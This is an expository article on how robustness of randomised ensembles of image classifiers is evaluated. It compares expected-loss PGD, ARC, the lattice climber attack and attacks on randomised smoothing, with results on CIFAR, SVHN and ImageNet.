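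When Pinot and colleagues checked their attack, doubling the number of steps to 200 made no difference, and accuracy fell to zero as the perturbation limit grew. They took this fall as proof that the defence did not mask gradients. Neither check could have found the problem that emerged later, because more steps do not help an attack that maximises the wrong loss, and even an inefficient attack succeeds if the limit is large enough.

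### Logits or losses

In a footnote, Pinot and colleagues recommend averaging the members' logits, and according to their supplement they did so for every PGD attack on the mixture. For the Carlini–Wagner attack, they noticed that averaging the losses worked better on some images, so they ran the attack both ways and kept whichever perturbation gave the higher expected error.

They explain that the usual advice to average logits suits a model that adds noise to its input, because its logits stay in the same range from one run to the next. But two separately trained networks can produce logits on very different scales for the same image, and the loss puts them on a common scale.

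Dbouk and Shanbhag credit Pinot and colleagues with expected-loss PGD and cite this argument about scale as their reason for it. In the supplement, however, the argument applies only to the Carlini–Wagner attack. The mistake has little effect on the re-evaluation, because Dbouk and Shanbhag tried both averages and found almost no difference.

### How ARC works

Dbouk and Shanbhag's own attack, ARC (Attacking Randomized ensembles of Classifiers), does not average anything. It deals with one member at a time and checks the true expected accuracy after each move. For linear members, two classes and a perturbation limit of $\epsilon$, it works as follows:

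1. Start with no change, $\delta = 0$, and put the members in order of weight, heaviest first.
2. For the next member, find the distance $\zeta$ from the clean image to its decision boundary, and the direction $g$ that reaches the boundary soonest.
3. If the boundary is within reach, add enough of $g$ to the current change to be sure of crossing it, then rescale the result to size $\epsilon$.
4. Compute the expected accuracy at the new point. Keep the new change if the accuracy is no higher than before, and otherwise go back to the old one.
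5. Repeat from step 2 until every member has had one turn.

Step 3 needs a formula, because the current change may be pushing the image away from this member's boundary. The candidate is

$$\hat\delta = \epsilon\,\frac{\delta + \beta g}{\lVert \delta + \beta g\rVert}, \qquad \beta = \frac{\epsilon}{\epsilon-\zeta}\,\lvert a+\zeta\rvert + \rho,$$

where $a$ is the distance by which $\delta$ has moved the image away from the boundary (negative if it has moved closer) and $\rho$ is a small positive number. The closer $\zeta$ is to $\epsilon$, the larger $\beta$ becomes, because a member at the edge of the attacker's reach needs nearly the whole budget.

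The candidate moves the image towards the boundary by $\gamma(\beta - a)$, where $\gamma = \epsilon/\lVert\delta+\beta g\rVert$ is the rescaling factor. By the triangle inequality, $\gamma$ is at least $\epsilon/(\epsilon+\beta)$, so the image crosses the boundary if $\epsilon(\beta-a)/(\epsilon+\beta) > \zeta$. This rearranges to $\beta > \epsilon(a+\zeta)/(\epsilon-\zeta)$, and ARC always chooses a $\beta$ that satisfies this condition.

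Steps 3 and 4 make ARC a consistent attack on linear members, unlike expected-loss PGD, which Dbouk and Shanbhag had proved inconsistent. Suppose every member is right on the clean image and some allowed change fools at least one of them. That member's boundary is then closer than $\epsilon$. If ARC has not fooled any member by the time it reaches this one, step 3 fools it, and the expected accuracy falls below 100%. Step 4 then prevents the accuracy from rising again.

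In the earlier example with perpendicular weight vectors and a limit of 1.2, expected-loss PGD fools neither member. ARC fools the first, which halves the expected accuracy to 50%. No attack can do better, because no change within that limit fools both members.

Neural networks have curved decision boundaries and usually more than two classes. For them, ARC approximates each member by a linear function around the current image, estimates the distance to the boundary with every other class, and moves the image toward the nearest boundary. It repeats the pass over the members, 20 times in the CIFAR tests, and recomputes the approximations as it goes.

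Checking every rival class is slow when there are many classes. On CIFAR-100, attacking the full test set took 50 minutes with all 99 rivals and under four minutes with only the four highest-scoring ones. The measured robust accuracy was 17.32% with all 99 rivals and 17.45% with four.

### What ARC found

Dbouk and Shanbhag reimplemented boosted adversarial training on several datasets and attacked the resulting ensembles with both methods. In a grid search with expected-loss PGD, the best weight for the first member was about 0.9. The table gives robust accuracy in percent under an L-infinity limit of 8/255, or 4/255 for ImageNet. SVHN is a dataset of house-number photographs. The ImageNet networks are ResNet-18s and the others are ResNet-20s.

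| Dataset | First member alone, PGD | First member alone, ARC | Ensemble, expected-loss PGD | Ensemble, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 53.55 | 49.01 | 65.99 | 52.01 |
| CIFAR-10 | 45.66 | 42.36 | 61.10 | 40.71 |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.29 | 18.36 | 33.37 | 17.45 |
| ImageNet | 24.33 | 21.03 | 35.92 | 19.54 |

On CIFAR-10, the ensemble seemed to score more than 15 points higher than a single network, but under ARC it scored about five points lower. The same reversal happened with four other architectures on CIFAR-10. Under an L2 limit of 128/255, the drops were smaller but still large, from 69.21% to 55.44% for the CIFAR-10 ensemble and from 49.62% to 42.09% for the ImageNet one.

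The five-point deficit comes from attacking the single network with PGD and the ensemble with ARC. When ARC is used on both, the deficit shrinks to 1.7 points on CIFAR-10 and from 4.8 to 1.5 points on ImageNet. The experiments therefore show convincingly that the second member did not help, but the evidence that it did harm is weaker than the headline figures suggest.

An evaluator could have shown that the 61.10% was too high from the members' separate results, without any new attack. The second member's robust accuracy is 0%, so the attacker can fool it on every image, and PGD leaves the first member wrong on 54.34% of images. If the attacker fools the first member wherever possible and the second everywhere else, then with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 the expected accuracy is at most 10% on 54.34% of the images and at most 90% on the rest, an average of 46.5%. Other weights cannot raise this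 limit above 50%.

ARC also fails this check. On SVHN, the first member has 49.01% robust accuracy under ARC and the second has 0%, so the ensemble's true robust accuracy cannot exceed 50% with any weights. The ensemble's measured accuracy under ARC was 52.01%, so ARC missed adversarial examples on at least 2% of the images.

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023) proved in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* that the best choice with two members is always either to draw them equally often or to use only one. Drawing at random helps only if the share of images on which the attacker can fool either member, but not both at once, is larger than the difference between the members' robust accuracies. An optimum at a weight of 0.9 that beats both alternatives is therefore a sign that the attack is missing some adversarial examples.

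ARC also did far better on an ensemble whose members are equally weak. Dbouk and Shanbhag tested three published DVERGE networks, each of which correctly classified about 87% of the images made to fool another of the three, but none of those made to fool itself. With equal weights and a limit of 8/255, the expected accuracy was 43.36% under expected-loss PGD and 14.88% under ARC. By the bound above, a majority vote among these networks would have at most 22.3% robust accuracy.

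### Why the averages failed

On the boosted ResNet-20 pair, when the first member's weight was between 0.8 and 1, attacking that member alone was more effective than either expected-loss or expected-logit PGD, which average over both members.

A likely reason is that the second member is not robust, and non-robust networks usually have much steeper gradients than adversarially trained ones. Suppose there are two classes, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, and the second member's margin gradient is 20 times as long as the first's. The attack has already fooled the second member, whose margin is −7, while the first still classifies the input correctly with a margin of 1. The two members' shares of influence on the next step under each average are as follows.

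| Quantity the attacker differentiates | First member | Second member |
|---|---|---|
| Expected logits | 31% | 69% |
| Expected loss | 11% | 89% |
| Expected softmax probability | 99% | 1% |

An attack that averages logits or losses uses most of its step to make an already fooled member more wrong, although that member has a weight of only a tenth in the expected accuracy. The first member of the CIFAR-10 pair classifies 75.96% of clean images correctly, so an attack that fooled only the second member would leave the pair's expected accuracy at 68%. The measured 61.10% is closer to this than to the 46.5% limit.

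The same imbalance would explain why restarts made this attack slightly weaker. A run can get a very high expected loss from the second member while the first remains correct.

Averaging the softmax probabilities instead gives a confidently wrong member almost no influence, as in the attack on EMPIR. Dbouk and Shanbhag report that in 2022 Zhang and colleagues, working independently of ARC, broke boosted adversarial training with *expected-softmax PGD*. The calculation above may explain why this attack could work where the other two averages did not.

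"APGD-L" means PGD on the expected logits in Dbouk and Shanbhag's 2022 paper, but PGD on the expected loss in their 2023 paper, which uses "APGD-S" for the softmax version.

### Members of similar strength

The averages do much better when every member is robust. Dbouk and Shanbhag trained eight ResNet-20 networks independently with L2 adversarial training, changing only the random seed. Each had a robust accuracy of about 62%. ARC was still the stronger attack for every ensemble size, but by a small margin compared with boosted pairs. Drawing from all eight members improved robust accuracy by less than three percentage points over using one. They recommend comparing future defences with this simple baseline.

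Their 2023 paper extends the comparison to L-infinity attacks at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. It also introduces *ARC-R*, which goes through the members in random order instead of by weight. When the weights are equal, the original order is arbitrary, and a fixed order can favour some members over others. The paper's defence, BARRE, trains the members one after another, each on adversarial images made against the whole ensemble so far, including the member in training. Boosted adversarial training uses attacks on only the first member, which leaves the second with no protection against attacks aimed at it.

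The table shows the expected accuracy in percent of ensembles with equal weights. The ResNet-18 ensembles have four members and the others have five.

| Ensemble | Expected-loss PGD | Expected-softmax PGD | ARC | ARC-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, independent | 49.31 | 49.34 | 46.73 | 45.77 |
| ResNet-20, BARRE | 49.79 | 49.75 | 48.05 | 47.35 |
| MobileNetV1, independent | 52.94 | 52.91 | 50.68 | 49.57 |
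| MobileNetV1, BARRE | 52.16 | 51.94 | 51.16 | 49.91 |
| ResNet-18, independent | 54.50 | 54.49 | 52.42 | 51.43 |
| ResNet-18, BARRE | 54.52 | 54.07 | 53.62 | 52.13 |

Expected-loss PGD overstates robust accuracy by two to four points here, compared with at least 20 points for the boosted pair on CIFAR-10. Averaging probabilities instead of losses changes the result by less than half a point, as expected if no member is much steeper or weaker than the others.

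Unlike the boosted pairs, these ensembles seem more robust than a single network. BARRE beats a single adversarially trained network by 5.4 points with ResNet-20, 3.7 with MobileNetV1 and 3.4 with ResNet-18. It beats an ensemble of independently trained members by only 0.3 to 1.6 points, about as much as the random order alone lowered ARC's figures. With MobileNetV1, the independently trained ensemble does better than BARRE under expected-loss PGD. A slightly stronger attack could easily change the order again.

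ARC was the strongest attack, but using it to train BARRE's second member made the ensemble less robust on the test set, even though the ensemble became more accurate on clean images and looked more robust on the training images. Dbouk and Shanbhag suspect that images made by ARC do not generalise well, and they trained with adaptive PGD instead.

The 2023 paper also compares random draws with summed logits as ways for a defender to combine members. A randomised ensemble is never less robust than its weakest member, because the attacker's best expected error is a convex function of the weights. An ensemble that sums logits can be. The paper gives an example with two linear members and two images. On each image, one member is right with a margin of 2 and the other is wrong with a margin of −6. The summed logits are therefore wrong on both images, while a fair draw between the members is right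 half the time. This remains true for small perturbations of the images.

### The lattice climber attack

ARC attacks one member at a time, which can be a disadvantage. Gnecco Heredia, Negrevergne and Chevaleyre (2023) developed an alternative in *Adversarial attacks for mixtures of classifiers* and published a revised version in 2025 as the *lattice climber attack*. The 2025 version compares ARC with expected-loss PGD on two linear members, varying the angle between their weight vectors from 0 to 180 degrees. ARC did better when the members were vulnerable in very different directions, and expected-loss PGD did better at some intermediate angles where a small region of allowed images fooled both members.

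The example with perpendicular weight vectors shows how ARC can do worse than expected-loss PGD. With the limit raised from 1.2 to 1.5, moving 1.06 against each member at once just fools both, with margins of −0.06. Expected-loss PGD finds this point because it moves in the direction halfway between the two members' own best attacks. ARC first moves the full 1.5 against one member. Its step against the other then gives $\beta \approx 3.1$, and after rescaling the margins are 0.34 and −0.35. The first member is correct again, so the expected accuracy is still 50%, although 0% was possible. At a limit of 2, the same single pass of ARC fools both members.

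Gnecco Heredia and colleagues use sets to describe the problem. For a given image, a group of ensemble members may have a common *vulnerability region*, a set of allowed changes that fool the whole group. The groups that have one can be ordered by inclusion, with single members at the bottom and larger groups above the smaller ones they contain. An attacker starts at the bottom and tries to move up a level at a time by fooling another member while still fooling the current ones.

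They want an attack to be *effective* and *maximal*. An effective attack reaches the bottom level whenever that is possible, a property Dbouk and Shanbhag call consistency. A maximal attack does not stop at fooling one group of members if some allowed change would fool that whole group and another member too. ARC is effective for linear members but not maximal, as the example shows. Expected-loss PGD is not even effective. The lattice climber has theoretical guarantees for linear members and two classes, and Gnecco Heredia and colleagues extend it to neural networks. In their experiments on synthetic and real data, it was better than existing attacks at fooling several members at once.

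A maximal group need not be the largest one. With margins of $1+t$, $1+t$ and $1-3t$, an attacker who fools the third member cannot add either of the others without losing it, yet lowering $t$ far enough would have fooled two. Fooling only the third member leaves expected accuracy at 2/3 instead of 1/3, and against a majority vote the attack fails. Finding a maximal group is still realistic for linear members, since checking whether one change can fool a given group is a convex problem. Meunier and colleagues argue that finding the largest group is NP-hard in general.

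For neural networks, an evaluator can run expected-loss PGD, expected-softmax PGD and ARC on each image, compute the exact expected accuracy for each of the three candidates, and keep the candidate with the lowest. This takes little more computation than running the attacks, and it would have given the right answer in the perpendicular example at both limits.

### Members that mask their own gradients

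All the attacks above assume that each member's gradient is useful. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, built ensembles for which this is false. They placed a small denoising network in front of an ordinary classifier, froze the classifier, and adversarially trained the denoiser for at most one epoch with a tiny learning rate. The combined network kept its clean accuracy and had none of the components that usually block gradients. Fifty steps of PGD with five restarts lowered its accuracy by only a few percentage points, but a variant of BPDA fooled it nearly every time.

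Attacks that use scores instead of gradients, such as AutoAttack's Square Attack, partly succeeded against one such network. Choosing at random among three such networks stopped these attacks too. Square Attack proposes a change to the input and keeps it if the score gets worse for the defender. If the ensemble uses a different network for the next query, the switch also changes the score, so the comparison becomes unreliable.

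With an adversarially trained classifier behind the denoiser, the ensemble had 90.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack and 18.2% under an adaptive attack designed for it. The 99% confidence intervals are ±2.5 and ±3.6 points, so the difference is far too large to be sampling error. Ensembles built on ordinary classifiers had almost no accuracy under the adaptive attack, although their AutoAttack scores were close to the best published ones.

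Boytsov and colleagues had reason to expect AutoAttack to do better, because Croce and Hein had used it successfully against more complicated randomised defences. When AutoAttack detects randomness, it prints an easily missed warning to use its version for randomised models. That version omits AutoAttack's only gradient-free attack. RobustBench, the public ranking based on AutoAttack, does not accept randomised defences.

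An evaluator can also randomise a network by accident. Some networks use dropout, which switches off random neurons during training and should be inactive afterwards. If the evaluator leaves such a network in training mode, it behaves much like a randomised ensemble, and its AutoAttack score may rise for the same reason.

Averaging exactly over the three members would remove the noise from the random draw, as in expected-loss PGD, but it would not fix the members' own gradients. An attacker has to solve both problems against this kind of ensemble, and one cannot tell from a low success rate which problem is responsible.

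### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing runs one network on many copies of an image, instead of running separate networks. It adds random Gaussian noise to each copy and returns the class that the network predicts most often. Pinot and colleagues note that a classifier with added noise can be seen as an infinite mixture of perturbed classifiers. In this view, smoothing takes a vote among those classifiers instead of drawing one at random.

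With infinitely many copies, this vote does have a gradient. Moving the image shifts the whole cloud of noise, so the share of copies that the network assigns to the true class changes gradually. If the noise $\eta$ has standard deviation $\sigma$ in every colour value, the gradient of that share is

$$\nabla_x \Pr[F(x+\eta) = y] = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\eta\,\mathbf{1}[F(x+\eta) = y]\big].$$

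An attacker could estimate this gradient from class labels alone, but the estimate is very noisy. The true gradient has a length of at most $0.4/\sigma$. On a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 colour values, the sampling error has a length of about $3.9/\sigma$ if half of 100 copies receive the true class, which is roughly ten times the gradient's maximum length.

Salman and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, therefore replaced each copy's vote with its softmax probabilities. With $m$ copies, their attack raises

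$$L(x') = -\log\Big(\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m} p_y(x'+\eta_j)\Big).$$

Each probability has an ordinary gradient through the network, so the attacker gets far more information from every copy. The same surrogate broke EMPIR's vote. Salman and colleagues distinguish it from the average of the copies' separate losses, which a few confidently wrong copies can dominate.

Summed logits approximate the vote more easily here than with separately trained networks. All copies pass through the same weights, so their logits are on the same scale and no copy is consistently steeper than the rest. A single copy may have an extreme logit by chance, but it is one of many and is replaced when the noise is next sampled. The shared weights also rule out the main problem in boosted adversarial training, where one member could be robust and another defenceless.

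The copies can still disagree on images near the decision boundary. If 55% of them give the true class a probability of 0.6 and the other 45% give it 0.05, the average is about 0.35, but the true class wins the vote. An attack's success therefore has to be measured on the vote itself. The test also needs many copies with fresh noise, because the attack may have adapted to the noise used to create it.
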